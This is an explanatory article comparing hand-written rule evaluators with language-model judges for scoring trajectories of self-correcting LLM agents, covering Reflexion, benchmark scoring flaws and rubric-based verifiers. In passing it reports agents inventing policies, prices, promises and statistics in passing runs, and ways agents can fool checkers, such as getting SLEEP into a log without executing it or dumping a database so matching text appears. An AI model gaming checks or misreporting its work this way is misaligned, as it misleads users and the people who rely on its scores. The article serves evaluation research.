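# Scoring agent trajectories in self-correcting agents: hand-written rules versus language-model judges

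## The retry loop and the evaluator's place in it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in many steps. The program gives the model a description of the task, the model writes an action, and the program carries out that action in an environment such as a website, a code interpreter, or a simulated kitchen. The program returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next action. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, made up of the agent's actions, what it observed after each, and its final answer.

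A self-correcting agent is built to recover from its failures without a person watching. After it attempts a task, an *evaluator* turns the trajectory into a verdict or a number, and the agent's program uses the result to decide whether to try again, what to remember or what to train on. Rule-based evaluators are code that checks conditions a programmer fixed in advance. LLM judges are language models prompted or trained to read a trajectory and score it. A score that changes the agent's later behaviour is called a *reward*, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error.

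Shinn (2023) demonstrated the idea in a talk, *Verbal RL via Self-Reflection*, using a task small enough to check by eye. Shinn asked OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5-Turbo for an 11-word sentence and got one with 10 words. When told to count the words one by one, the model counted correctly and offered a replacement that it described as an 11-word sentence but that had 12. The model found this error too when it counted again. Its third sentence had 11 words, and the exchange ended.

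This is a *retry loop*, in which an agent attempts a task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and the agent tries again if the attempt fails. Here the evaluator was the model itself, which counted the words. A line of code would have used less compute with no risk of miscounting, and there is little reason to check a word limit any other way. But for many of the tasks people want agents to do, no such simple check exists, or it covers only part of what matters.

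### Reflexion, step by step

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and colleagues, 2023) tests both hand-written rules and language-model judges as evaluators. Its agent has three components and a memory. The Actor is a language model that produces the actions. In most of the experiments it follows ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. The Evaluator scores the finished trajectory. The Self-Reflection model, also a language model, writes a short text about what went wrong, and the memory stores these texts.

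One round goes as follows. The Actor attempts the task and leaves a trajectory. The Evaluator scores it, often with nothing more than a pass or a fail. On a pass the loop ends. On a fail the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and whatever the memory already holds, and writes a *self-reflection*: a text about the failed attempt for the agent to read before the next one. The program adds this text to the memory, resets the environment to its starting state, and runs the Actor again with the memory in its prompt. The loop goes on until the Evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out. (The printed pseudocode joins these two conditions with an "or" that would keep the loop running after a pass. The description in the text makes clear that a pass ends it.)

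Shinn and colleagues usually capped the memory at one to three reflections, because the models of the time could read only a limited amount of text at once. In reinforcement learning, an agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In Reflexion, the policy is the language model together with its memory. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns about a task has to be stored in those few reflections.

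A bare "fail" does not identify which of thirty actions was the mistake, so the Self-Reflection model has to work that out from the trajectory. This is known in reinforcement learning as the credit assignment problem. The model also treats the verdict as correct, so if the verdict is wrong, it explains an error that never happened. The prompt for household tasks, for example, contains the words "You were unsuccessful in completing the task" and a request for a new plan.

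Shinn and colleagues used a different evaluator for each kind of task. For HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator was exact match, which passes an answer if it agrees with the dataset's stored answer. For household tasks, they tried a hand-written heuristic and, separately, a language model that classified the attempt. For code, the agent ran its programs against tests it had written.

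Exact match is the most dependable of these, but it needs an answer key. In Shinn and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the evaluator checks each trial against the true answer and the agent receives the result. Their description of the agent as correcting its mistakes without access to the true answer is therefore accurate only for the prompt. In one example, the agent must name the profession that John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster share. It answers "novelist and screenwriter", the evaluator marks this wrong, and on the next trial it answers "novelist" and passes. A deployed agent would not get this feedback on a question with no recorded answer.

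### The household experiment

The best-known Reflexion result comes from a set of simulated chores. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned scenes from a robotics simulator into text games. Each game lists the furniture in a room and states a goal, such as heating a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. The player types commands (go to, open, take, heat), and the game describes the outcome or prints "Nothing happens" if the command fails. The six types of task range from moving one object to cleaning, heating or cooling it first. In all of them the player has to find the object, often by opening one drawer after another. Shridhar and colleagues set aside 134 games in rooms absent from the training games. Shinn and colleagues ran their agent on 134 ALFWorld games with GPT-3, now a very old model, as the Actor.

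The paper's heuristic stops an attempt and triggers a reflection if the agent takes the same action and gets the same response for more than 3 cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions in one attempt. The first condition targets what the paper calls hallucination, typically an agent that proceeds as though it were holding an object it never picked up. The second targets inefficient planning. Checking for repetition was sensible because Shridhar and colleagues had already found that an agent that always chooses its most likely action tends to repeat a failed one, since the response "Nothing happens" gives it no new information.

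One of the worked examples in the reflection prompt illustrates the first condition. The agent has picked up a mug it is supposed to heat. It walks to a stove burner and examines it four times in a row, and each time the game's response is that there is a pan on the burner. The attempt counts as a fail, and the reflection that follows is that the agent was stuck in a loop and should have heated the mug.

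Another example, from the agent's own runs, better shows what a reflection contributes. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent finds both on desk 1 and takes the mug. It then walks to desk 2 to look for a lamp, although it has just seen one, and twice tries to switch on a lamp that is not there. In its reflection, the agent attributes the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp, and also notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second trial, it goes to desk 1, takes the mug, and switches on the lamp, which completes the task. The diagnosis looks wrong, since the successful attempt also takes the mug first. The second trial probably succeeded because the reflection recorded where the lamp was.

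Over 12 trials, the agent with the heuristic solved 130 of the 134 tasks. The control, ReAct without reflection, was a fair one because it had the same retries and lacked only the reflections. Whenever the heuristic called for a reflection, the control skipped it, reset the environment and started again. In the code that Shinn and colleagues published, a baseline run is the same loop with the reflection memory switched off. The control stopped improving between trials 6 and 7, and Shinn and colleagues put the final gap at 22 percentage points, which would leave the control at about 75 percent. A task solved on any trial stays solved in the count, so retrying alone pushes both curves up, and the gap between them is the evidence that the reflections helped.

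Shinn and colleagues also plotted a curve for runs in which a GPT model, rather than the heuristic, classified the attempts. Like the other curves, it shows the cumulative share of tasks solved after each trial. They give no figure for these runs in the text, and the figure of 130 is for the heuristic runs only. The height of the curve would not show which evaluator judged better, because it measures tasks solved rather than correct verdicts.

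### What the heuristic decided

The two lines of hand-written rules cannot tell a successful trajectory from a failed one, and they did not have to in this experiment, because ALFWorld signals when a task is complete. The 130 is therefore not evidence that they can. The game engine keeps a formal description of the room, so it can establish whether the hot mug is in the coffee machine. Shinn and colleagues describe two separate requirements for a Reflexion agent, a heuristic for termination and a binary reward model. For ALFWorld, they took the reward from the environment and checked it at every step to see whether the agent had solved the task.

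The heuristic only determined when to give up on an attempt. Its two rules detected two particular ways an attempt could go badly, but didn't check whether the chore got done. An agent that took 29 aimless actions without repeating itself and then announced that it had finished would pass both rules without having achieved anything.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that a weak agent can make good use of written notes about its failures when it has a reliable signal of success. I would not extend that claim to agents that must determine for themselves whether they have succeeded, as they usually must outside a simulator.

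### A verdict is not enough: WebShop

A second experiment went badly, for reasons that have little to do with the evaluator's verdict. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, in which an agent receives a request in ordinary English and has to search for a matching product, choose the options and buy it. WebShop scores the purchase by rule. Each request has a list of required attributes and options and a price limit. The score is the fraction of these conditions that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that drops if the product is of the wrong type. For example, one request asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost under 90 dollars, which gives four conditions: waterproof, soft sole, colour and price. Sneakers that miss only the soft sole score 0.75, and the attempt counts as a failure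 because success requires a score of 1.

Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 100 such requests and stopped after four trials. Accuracy had gone from 33 to 35 percent with reflection and from 33 to 34 percent without it, a difference of one task. Yao and colleagues measured a success rate of 59.6 percent for their best human shoppers, so there was room to improve. Shinn and colleagues report that the agent was not writing helpful reflections, and they trace many of the failures to the quality of the shop's search results rather than to the agent's planning. In ALFWorld, a note that the lamp is on desk 1 helps the agent a great deal on the next trial. A note that the search returned the wrong shoes helps much less if the agent cannot think of a better query, and even a perfect evaluator would not fix that.

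### False passes and false fails

Testing an evaluator requires a *reference label* for each trajectory, a verdict that the tester treats as true because it comes from human annotators or from a trusted check. The evaluator can then go wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is a failed trajectory that it accepts, and a *false fail* is a successful trajectory that it rejects. Suppose an agent produces 100 trajectories, of which 40 really succeeded (the numbers are invented):

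| Reference label | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 36 | 4 (false fails) | 40 |
| Failed | 12 (false passes) | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The false-pass rate is the share of failed trajectories that the evaluator accepts, here 12 out of 60, or 20 percent. The false-fail rate is the share of successful trajectories that it rejects, here 4 out of 40, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, here 36 out of 48, or 75 percent.

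Precision depends on the agent as well as the evaluator. If the same evaluator, with the same error rates, scores a weaker agent that succeeds only 10 times in 100, it accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures, and precision falls to 9 out of 27, or 33 percent. In general, if the agent succeeds with frequency s, and the evaluator has false-pass rate p and false-fail rate f, precision is s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)p]. A precision figure measured on one agent therefore may not hold for another, or for the same agent on harder tasks.

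The ALFWorld experiment had essentially no false passes, because only the environment could declare a success. The heuristic could still cut off an attempt at action 30 that would have succeeded at action 35. This would use up one of twelve trials, but it is not strictly a false fail, since the trajectory had not yet succeeded when the program stopped it. When the evaluator also has to certify success, false passes and false fails both become possible, and they have different effects. Shinn and colleagues regard the false pass as worse in their discussion of self-written tests for code.

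How much an error matters depends on what the agent's program does with the verdict, and there are three main uses. The first is retrying, where a false pass ends the loop with the task undone and a false fail discards finished work. The second is memory, where verdicts determine which attempts and lessons the agent will read later, so a wrong one can mislead it on future tasks. Reflexion uses verdicts for both retrying and memory, though its notes serve only further attempts at the same task. The third is training, where the score adjusts the model's weights, so nobody can read and delete an error as they could in a note.

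## Scoring a trajectory with hand-written rules

A rule-based evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same input, costs almost nothing to run, and lets the programmer trace any verdict to the line of code that produced it. Programmers build these evaluators from a few kinds of rule, and passing each kind shows something different about the trajectory.

### Matching an answer

The simplest rule is exact match with a stored answer, which Shinn and colleagues used for HotpotQA. A pass is strong evidence that the agent's answer is right, provided the stored answer is right and hard to guess, but it gives no information about how the agent found the answer. A fail is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, because a correct answer can take many forms. In an example from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an agent was asked which national park is closest to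 the largest city in Maine. It replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the reply because it accepted only the park's name.

An audit in *NeuroState-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, shows the same imbalance. Two annotators reviewed 193 answers that an automatic matcher had already scored. They confirmed all 97 that it had accepted. Of the 96 it had rejected, they judged 45 correct in meaning, 36 wrong and 15 unclear. The auditors deliberately chose particular kinds of case for the sample, so 45 in 96 is not the matcher's error rate on the whole benchmark.

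A programmer can loosen the rule so that the stored answer only has to appear somewhere in the reply. The looser rule accepts the full sentence about Acadia, but it also accepts a reply that the park is *not* Acadia, or one that lists every park in the state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn about both problems, and about stored answers so short that a random reply may contain them. In one task they examined, the reply only had to contain the text "4".

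The stored answer can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any others. Two remained, at $402 and $306. The agent made every change the task called for and correctly answered $708, but the script failed the run because the reply did not contain the stored answer, "1628".

### Signs of a stuck agent

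Rules about repetition and length don't require a stored answer. Like the ALFWorld heuristic, they can show that an agent has stopped making progress or used up its budget, but not that it has succeeded.

The rule must also avoid stopping good runs. An agent that reloads a page until a file finishes processing has a good reason to repeat its action, so the rule should compare the environment's responses as well as the actions. An agent that keeps clicking a disabled button, an example Lù and colleagues give, gets the same response each time. A sensible step limit starts from the length of known successful runs and adds room for a slower route.

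### Order, arguments and amounts

An agent can reach the right result through steps its operator would not allow. Mohammadi (2026) studies this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. The agent receives a refund request and has seven tools: three look up the customer, the order and the item's refund policy, and the other four check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and send a reply. A written procedure sets out how to use them. The cases cover six situations, including full refunds, refunds reduced by a restocking fee, expired refund windows and orders that belong to someone else.

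The refund tool is deliberately permissive. It checks that the order exists and hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. It doesn't check eligibility, and Mohammadi notes that a real payment system would behave the same way. Only a rule applied to the trajectory can detect that the agent skipped the eligibility check.

A rule on the *order of steps* might require a passed eligibility check before any refund. An agent can satisfy this rule and still ignore the details of the check. Suppose an order cost 100 euros and the check authorised a refund of 90 because of a restocking fee. An agent that runs the check and then refunds 100 has followed the required order. To catch this error, the programmer needs a rule on *amounts* that compares the refund with the authorised figure.

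Rules on *arguments* test where the agent got the values it passes to its tools. Mohammadi's checker keeps a pool of known values, which starts with the email address and order number in the request and grows with every value returned by a successful tool call. If the agent asks for the policy on a product code that is not in the pool, it has invented the code. But a value in the pool can still be the wrong one to use. For example, the check doesn't catch an agent that looks up the same order twice, because the order number is genuine both times.

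### Checking the final state

A *state check* queries the environment after the attempt, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent says it did or which steps it took. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores customer-service agents this way, comparing the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state that an annotator recorded in advance. Some tasks also require particular text in the agent's replies.

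Zhu and colleagues set three conditions for a good state check. The accepted states should include every state that a successful attempt could produce. The check should cover what the agent was supposed to leave alone as well as what it was supposed to change. The goal state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change can't produce it.

A check can also go wrong by looking for a trace that is easy to leave without doing the task. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The benchmark originally detected this attack by looking for the command SLEEP in the log, but an agent could get the word into the log without the database executing the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5 percent.

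Even a perfect check of the final state doesn't cover how the agent reached that state or what it told the user. At Mohammadi's desk, a full-price refund issued without an eligibility check creates the same record as one issued properly.

### A refund checker in pseudocode

The following evaluator combines several of these rules for the refund task. It is a shortened version of Mohammadi's checker.

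```
function score(trajectory):
    customer = none        # the verified customer
    owner    = {}          # order -> customer it belongs to
    allowed  = {}          # order -> amount authorised
    acted    = false

    for step in trajectory:
        if step failed: continue
        if step is get_customer:
            customer = step.result.customer
        if step is lookup_order:
            owner[step.order] = step.result.customer
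        if step is check_eligibility and step.result.eligible:
            allowed[step.order] = step.result.amount

        if step is issue_refund:
            if customer is none or owner[step.order] != customer:
                return FAIL, "identity"
            if step.order not in allowed:
                return FAIL, "eligibility"
            if |step.amount - allowed[step.order]| >= 0.01:
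                return FAIL, "amount"
            acted = true
        if step is escalate:
            acted = true

    if not acted:
        return FAIL, "ending: no refund and no escalation"
    if trajectory lacks a single reply as its last step:
        return FAIL, "ending: reply missing or misplaced"
    return PASS
```

The program reads the trajectory once and records what the agent has established so far. The 100-euro refund in the example above fails the "amount" rule. Returning the name of the broken rule with the verdict requires no further checking and gives a self-correcting agent much more useful information than a fail verdict alone.

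A major flaw in this evaluator is that an agent can escalate every case without looking at it, then send a polite reply, and break none of the rules. Such an agent would also pass Mohammadi's full set of eight rules, because they restrict how an agent may issue a refund but never require one. To reject it, the programmer has to add an outcome check that tests whether a customer who was due a refund received it. Mohammadi adds such a check when scoring a real agent.

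### Coverage and brittleness

To measure what the eight rules catch, Mohammadi wrote a script that handles every case correctly, which gave 100 clean runs. A second program made faulty runs by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the tool calls, so that every response still came from the environment. It produced 50 runs for each of six types of fault. The type and position of each fault were already known, so no human had to label anything.

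| Injected fault (50 runs each) | Runs the eight rules catch | Runs with a wrong refund or escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without an eligibility check | 50 | 25 |
| Refund of an unauthorised amount | 50 | 50 |
| Policy lookup for an invented product code | 50 | 0 |
| Stop before refunding or escalating | 50 | 50 |
| Second order lookup in place of the policy lookup | 0 | 0 |
| Invented promise added to the reply | 0 | 0 |

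The rules caught all 200 faults of four types and none of the 100 faults of the other two, and they rejected no clean runs. A state check alone would have caught only the 125 faults in the last column. On these runs, the rules about the agent's steps caught 75 more faults, which did not change the outcome.

Mohammadi wrote the correct script to satisfy every rule, so the absence of false alarms on the 100 correct runs is less impressive than it sounds. The two zeros occurred because none of the eight rules requires the agent to read the refund policy or checks the text of the reply.

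The first gap looks easy to close. Mohammadi added a ninth rule that requires the correct script's full sequence of steps: customer, order, policy, eligibility, then a refund or an escalation, then the reply. This rule caught all 50 runs with the redundant lookup and still rejected no clean runs.

The ninth rule did far worse on a real agent. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, handle 60 cases. The original rules and the outcome check rejected 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early, and accepted the other 47. The ninth rule rejected 27 of those 47. The agent escalated more than once in 25 of them, escalated without an eligibility check in 17, and looked up the customer twice in 2. Some runs fall into more than one of these groups. A more lenient version of the rule, which allowed extra calls as long as the required ones came in order, still rejected the 17 runs that lacked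 an eligibility check.

Most of these rejections look like false fails. The procedure requires an eligibility check before any money moves, and an escalation moves no money. Escalating twice is untidy, but the case still ends where it should. However, 27 out of 47 isn't a measured false-fail rate, because nobody labelled the 47 runs by hand. Some of the runs may also contain faults that the eight rules miss.

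The ninth rule fitted the scripted runs perfectly because it was a copy of the script. Most of the eight original rules forbid particular acts, such as a refund to the wrong person, and allow anything else. The ninth prescribes a fixed sequence of steps, so it rejects every departure, even a harmless one. Programmers who extend a checker to catch more faults tend to write rules like the ninth, and the wrong rejections appear only on runs from an unscripted agent. Any new rule is therefore worth testing on such runs before it controls a retry loop.

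### Where benchmark scripts go wrong

Benchmarks for agents usually come with a hand-written scoring script for each task, and several teams have compared the scripts' results with human judgments. Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks for web agents. Measured against the experts' labels, the benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 83.8 percent, but they marked only 55.9 percent of the successful trajectories as successful.

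Errors on this scale distort comparisons between agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common types of website, an agent built on GPT-4o had a success rate of 42.3 percent according to the experts and 25.6 percent according to the rules. For an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 33.3 and 29.5 percent, so the weaker agent ranked first under the rules. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which reanalyses the same data, reports an average gap of 9.8 percentage points between the rule-based and human success rates.

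State checks do better than that. OSWorld-Verified, a revised benchmark of tasks on a Linux desktop, uses scripts to test whether the expected state came about. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited the scripts' verdicts on 361 tasks. They reviewed every accepted run and found no false passes. Two annotators then reviewed the rejected runs. One found 37 false fails and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, the scripts had accepted 55.9 percent of the runs, or about 202. Adding the 34 raises the success rate to about 65 percent, so the scripts had rejected roughly one in seven successful runs.

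Cui and colleagues trace the false fails to three causes:

- **A valid route that the script did not allow for.** One task was to change the language of the Chrome browser to Korean. The agent did it with shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the script rejected the result.
- **An unexpected form of a correct answer.** The agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script's list of accepted names included "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but not that one.
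- **An ambiguous task.** A request to add a column to a table with columns A and B led the agent to fill column D, and the script looked only at column C.

The pattern is similar on phones. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of the built-in checker in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Android apps. On their subset of the tasks, the checker had a precision of 98.6 percent and accepted 87.2 percent of the real successes. Those percentages are consistent with the checker rejecting ten successful trajectories and accepting one failed trajectory, out of 205 in total.

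State checks can also be too lenient, as the scripts of τ-bench show. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that did nothing, and it passed 6 percent of the retail tasks and 38 percent of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35 percent. The benchmark includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final state for these is an unchanged database. An agent that printed the entire database did slightly better than the idle one, passing 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks, because its output contained any text the script checked for.

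The difference comes from the goal states. An agent is very unlikely to switch a browser to Korean by accident, so finding the browser in Korean is good evidence of success. An unchanged database is weak evidence, because the database stays unchanged both when an agent correctly refuses the request and when it crashes at the first step. A state check gives more false passes when an agent can easily reach the accepted state without doing the task, and running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to test for this. It gives more false fails when the programmer has left out more of the legitimate end states. A few successful runs by people who have not read the script would help expose these omissions.

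The clean result for OSWorld-Verified also has a limit. Zhu and colleagues noted that the original OSWorld's scripts check only the parts of the system relevant to the task. An agent that completed the task but also deleted an unrelated folder would pass.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for related damage in τ-bench runs that had passed. They had GPT-5 read the transcripts and mark violations such as breaking company policy, misstating it to the customer, or making up prices and flight details. Depending on the agent and the type of task, between 27 and 78 percent of the passing runs contained at least one violation. The researchers read all 131 marked airline runs themselves and confirmed about 94 percent. On the retail tasks, counting violations as failures cut Mistral-Large-3's success rate from 68 to 16 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61 to 27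 percent, which put Mistral-Large-3 behind Kimi-K2-Thinking.

Whether these runs count as false passes depends on how the verdict will be used. A state check only tests whether the database is in the right state, and in these runs it was. But an airline that has to honour an invented policy would be unlikely to consider the conversation a success, and an agent that stores the run as a good example may repeat the invention. Some runs passed by accident. The simulated customer occasionally ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed a change, so the agent never got to make the change, and the script recorded a success.

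### What rules cost

Writing the rules takes most of the effort. Lù and colleagues say that designing task-specific checks is slow work for experts, and Wang and colleagues say the same about adding new tasks or apps. Cui and colleagues trained an agent on 6,000 tasks, and few teams could write and debug a separate script for each of that many. The effort is easier to justify at the refund desk, where one set of eight rules covers all six types of case because the rules encode a procedure that every case shares. A company that handles thousands of refunds under one policy writes the checker once, whereas a general-purpose assistant that gets a new kind of request every hour would need new rules each time.

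Rules also need upkeep. Many of the Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld ran on live websites, and the scoring scripts located information by the internal labels of page elements. When the sites changed their layout, addresses and functions, 13 of the 46 tasks broke. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's measured success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. They recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released. The live web can't be frozen, so somebody has to keep repairing the checks for an agent that works there.

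Hand-written rules cannot check some goals. Mohammadi inserted promises into otherwise correct replies, including a 10-euro voucher, a courier pickup and a cancelled subscription. A rule that searches for the word "voucher" would miss the other two, and it would reject an honest reply about a voucher the customer had received. To avoid both errors, the evaluator has to work out what the reply asserts and compare it with what the tools returned. Open-ended tasks raise the same difficulty, as do the unwritten standards that experienced staff follow, which Cao and colleagues leave outside their method.

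## Scoring a trajectory with a language model

A language model can check the promises in an agent's reply using only the task description and a record of the attempt. The judge's builder decides what the model receives, which can be anything from the agent's final reply to every screenshot of the run. The builder also decides whether to ask for a single verdict, a verdict on each step, or points on a list of criteria. A program then has to turn the answer into a score that the agent can act on.

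### Judging from the last screenshot

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, built early language-model judges for agents that operate websites and phones. Their simplest design sends the user's request, the agent's actions, its reply and the last screenshot to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepted images. They prompt the model to write some reasoning and then the word "success" or "failure".

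The prompt for web tasks also includes criteria for success. If the user wanted information, the agent's reply has to contain it or state that it is unavailable. If the user wanted to reach a page or change some content, the model should ignore the reply and look at the actions and the final page. An agent that lists a shop's most-searched items without ever sorting them by number of searches has probably failed, even if its list looks plausible.

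In the other design, a vision model describes the screenshot in words, and a language model then reads the description along with the request and the actions. Pan and colleagues trained their vision model, based on the open model Qwen-VL-chat, on 1,263 screenshots. GPT-4V drafted the descriptions, and the researchers removed or corrected the bad ones. They did not give the vision model the user's request, because with it the model was more likely to describe things that were relevant to the request but not on the page.

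| Judge | Agreement on WebArena | Agreement on Android tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, directly | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Captioner, then GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Captioner, then Mixtral (an open model) | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, directly | 68.0% | 70.2% |

Pan and colleagues quote a range of 74.4 to 92.9 percent, which covers the first three rows but not the last, a baseline. Captioning made a decent judge possible with open models but made little difference to the judges built on GPT-4.

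The Android column is better evidence of the judges' accuracy than the WebArena column. The WebArena agent succeeded on only about 14 percent of its tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the reference labels about 86 percent of the time. Those labels also came from WebArena's own test scripts, which reject many successful runs. People labeled the Android runs, which came from three agents of very different ability and from human demonstrators.

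Pan and colleagues examined a sample of the WebArena verdicts and traced about half of the GPT-4 judges' errors to faulty reasoning and about 30 percent to ambiguous tasks. Misread screenshots and missing details in captions accounted for 10 percent or less. About 10 percent of the correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. In one case the judge rightly failed a run but blamed the agent for not adding up a total, when the agent's actual mistake was including non-food orders. An agent that reads such an explanation before its next attempt would fix the wrong thing, though the error does no harm if the program uses only the verdict.

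For some phone tasks, the judge scored each step instead. It received descriptions of the screen before and after an action and chose one of four labels: goal reached, towards the goal, not sure, or away from the goal. An action that completes the task scores 1, one that makes progress scores a fixed value *p* of zero or more, and one that contributes nothing scores a negative value *d*. For example, if the goal is to buy coffee in the Starbucks app and the agent is in the Amazon app, going back to the home screen counts as progress. When the judge scores the whole run, every step scores 0 except the last, which scores 1 or 0.

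Human annotators agreed with 43 of 50 sampled step labels from the judge. Scoring by step takes one model call per action rather than one per run. Each call also covers only a single change of screen, so the judge cannot detect when the agent is repeating earlier steps.

### Choosing the screenshots

The last screenshot often lacks the evidence a judge needs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent was asked to create a subfolder on a phone. It created the folder and then moved to another screen, and judges rejected the run because the final screenshot didn't show the folder. Pan and colleagues had tried adding earlier screenshots, but this did not improve their judges, probably because the models of the time handled long inputs badly. Later designers therefore looked for ways to include only the relevant screenshots.

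*WebJudge*, which comes from *An Illusion of Progress?*, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and lists the key points that a successful run must satisfy. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model summarises each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. The program keeps those that reach a set threshold.
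3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

WebJudge's verdicts agreed with human labels about 85 percent of the time on tasks from live websites. It leaves out the agent's final reply because some agents do not give one and replies often contain invented claims. It also needs a separate call for every screenshot, which makes long runs expensive to judge. The same team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate the screenshots, so that the larger model needs only two calls per run.

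Wang and colleagues tried a much simpler judge on MobileJudgeBench, their set of 931 human-labelled phone trajectories. It makes one model call, with a prompt that gives the task and then the actions in order, with up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, each shrunk to at most 600 pixels on its longer side. Its instructions, a few lines long, are to judge the outcome rather than the route, accept a goal reached midway unless the agent later undid it, count corrected mistakes as success, and be neither too strict nor too lenient.

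Giving this judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. Most of the gain came from the first few extra screenshots. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, accuracy was 83.8 percent with one screenshot, 89.6 percent with eight and 90.8 percent with 48. Choosing screenshots around informative actions, such as typing or switching apps, did no better than spacing them evenly.

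Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so on this benchmark the simple judge nearly always receives the entire run. In another test, Wang and colleagues held the total number of pixels fixed and allowed 192 screenshots at a quarter of the previous resolution. Accuracy with GPT-5-mini fell to 86.7 percent, probably because the pictures were blurrier, since so few runs had any extra screenshots to add.

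Other inputs mattered less. When the judge was given three full-size screenshots, adding the phone's list of screen elements changed accuracy by less than half a point. Adding the agent's written reasoning raised accuracy by 1.6 points with GPT-5-mini but did not raise it with Qwen2.5-VL, an open model.

### Turning the answer into a score

A program can use a pass or fail verdict directly, but some uses need a finer scale. The judge's stated confidence does not provide one. Whichever model it ran on, the simple judge reported high confidence in at least 95 percent of its verdicts and never reported low confidence.

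A judge can be more accurate when it passes runs that reach most of the required states instead of requiring all of them. The judge in the phone benchmark A3 breaks each task into the states the agent must reach, checks them separately, and passes the run only if the agent reached them all. With GPT-5-mini, this rule accepted 63.8 percent of the real successes at a precision of 92.3 percent. When Wang and colleagues lowered the requirement to 80 percent of the states, the judge accepted 77.4 percent of the successes, its precision fell to 85.6 percent, and overall accuracy rose by about three points.

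They also counted votes across six judge designs running on the same model. Accepting a run on three votes gave a precision of 90.0 percent and caught 93.3 percent of the successes. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1 percent but caught only 67.4 percent of the successes. A builder can therefore choose whether to risk accepting more failures or rejecting more successes, though running six judges costs more than running one.

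Both methods depend on which states they count. If a model adds a state that the task doesn't require, a good run loses credit for not reaching it.

### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Universal Verifier*, an attempt to make such a list of criteria, or *rubric*, reliable. The verifier is built for web tasks and has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts.

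A language model writes the rubric from the task description alone. In early versions, one call both wrote the rubric and scored the trajectory, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. The prompts also forbid criteria that the user never asked for. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An older rubric required a ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, and the run scored 5 out of 9. Without those three criteria, it scored 5 out of 6, which was enough to pass.

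The criteria must not overlap, so that the agent loses points for a mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname. It lost points for picking Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but still earned the points for finding Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are *conditional*. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the criterion about ordinary blueberries counts only if organic ones are unavailable.

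The verifier then uses a model to rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. For each criterion, the program keeps the few most relevant screenshots as evidence, preferring later ones in a tie. WebJudge rates screenshots against the task as a whole, so if a criterion depends on one brief screen, it could drop that screenshot and keep less relevant ones. Rating screenshots against each criterion makes this less likely.

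The language model scores each trajectory twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the screenshots as well. A difference between the two scores can expose a claim the agent invented, and when the agent's account conflicts with the screenshots, the model relies on the screenshots. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent, but the abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8 percent.

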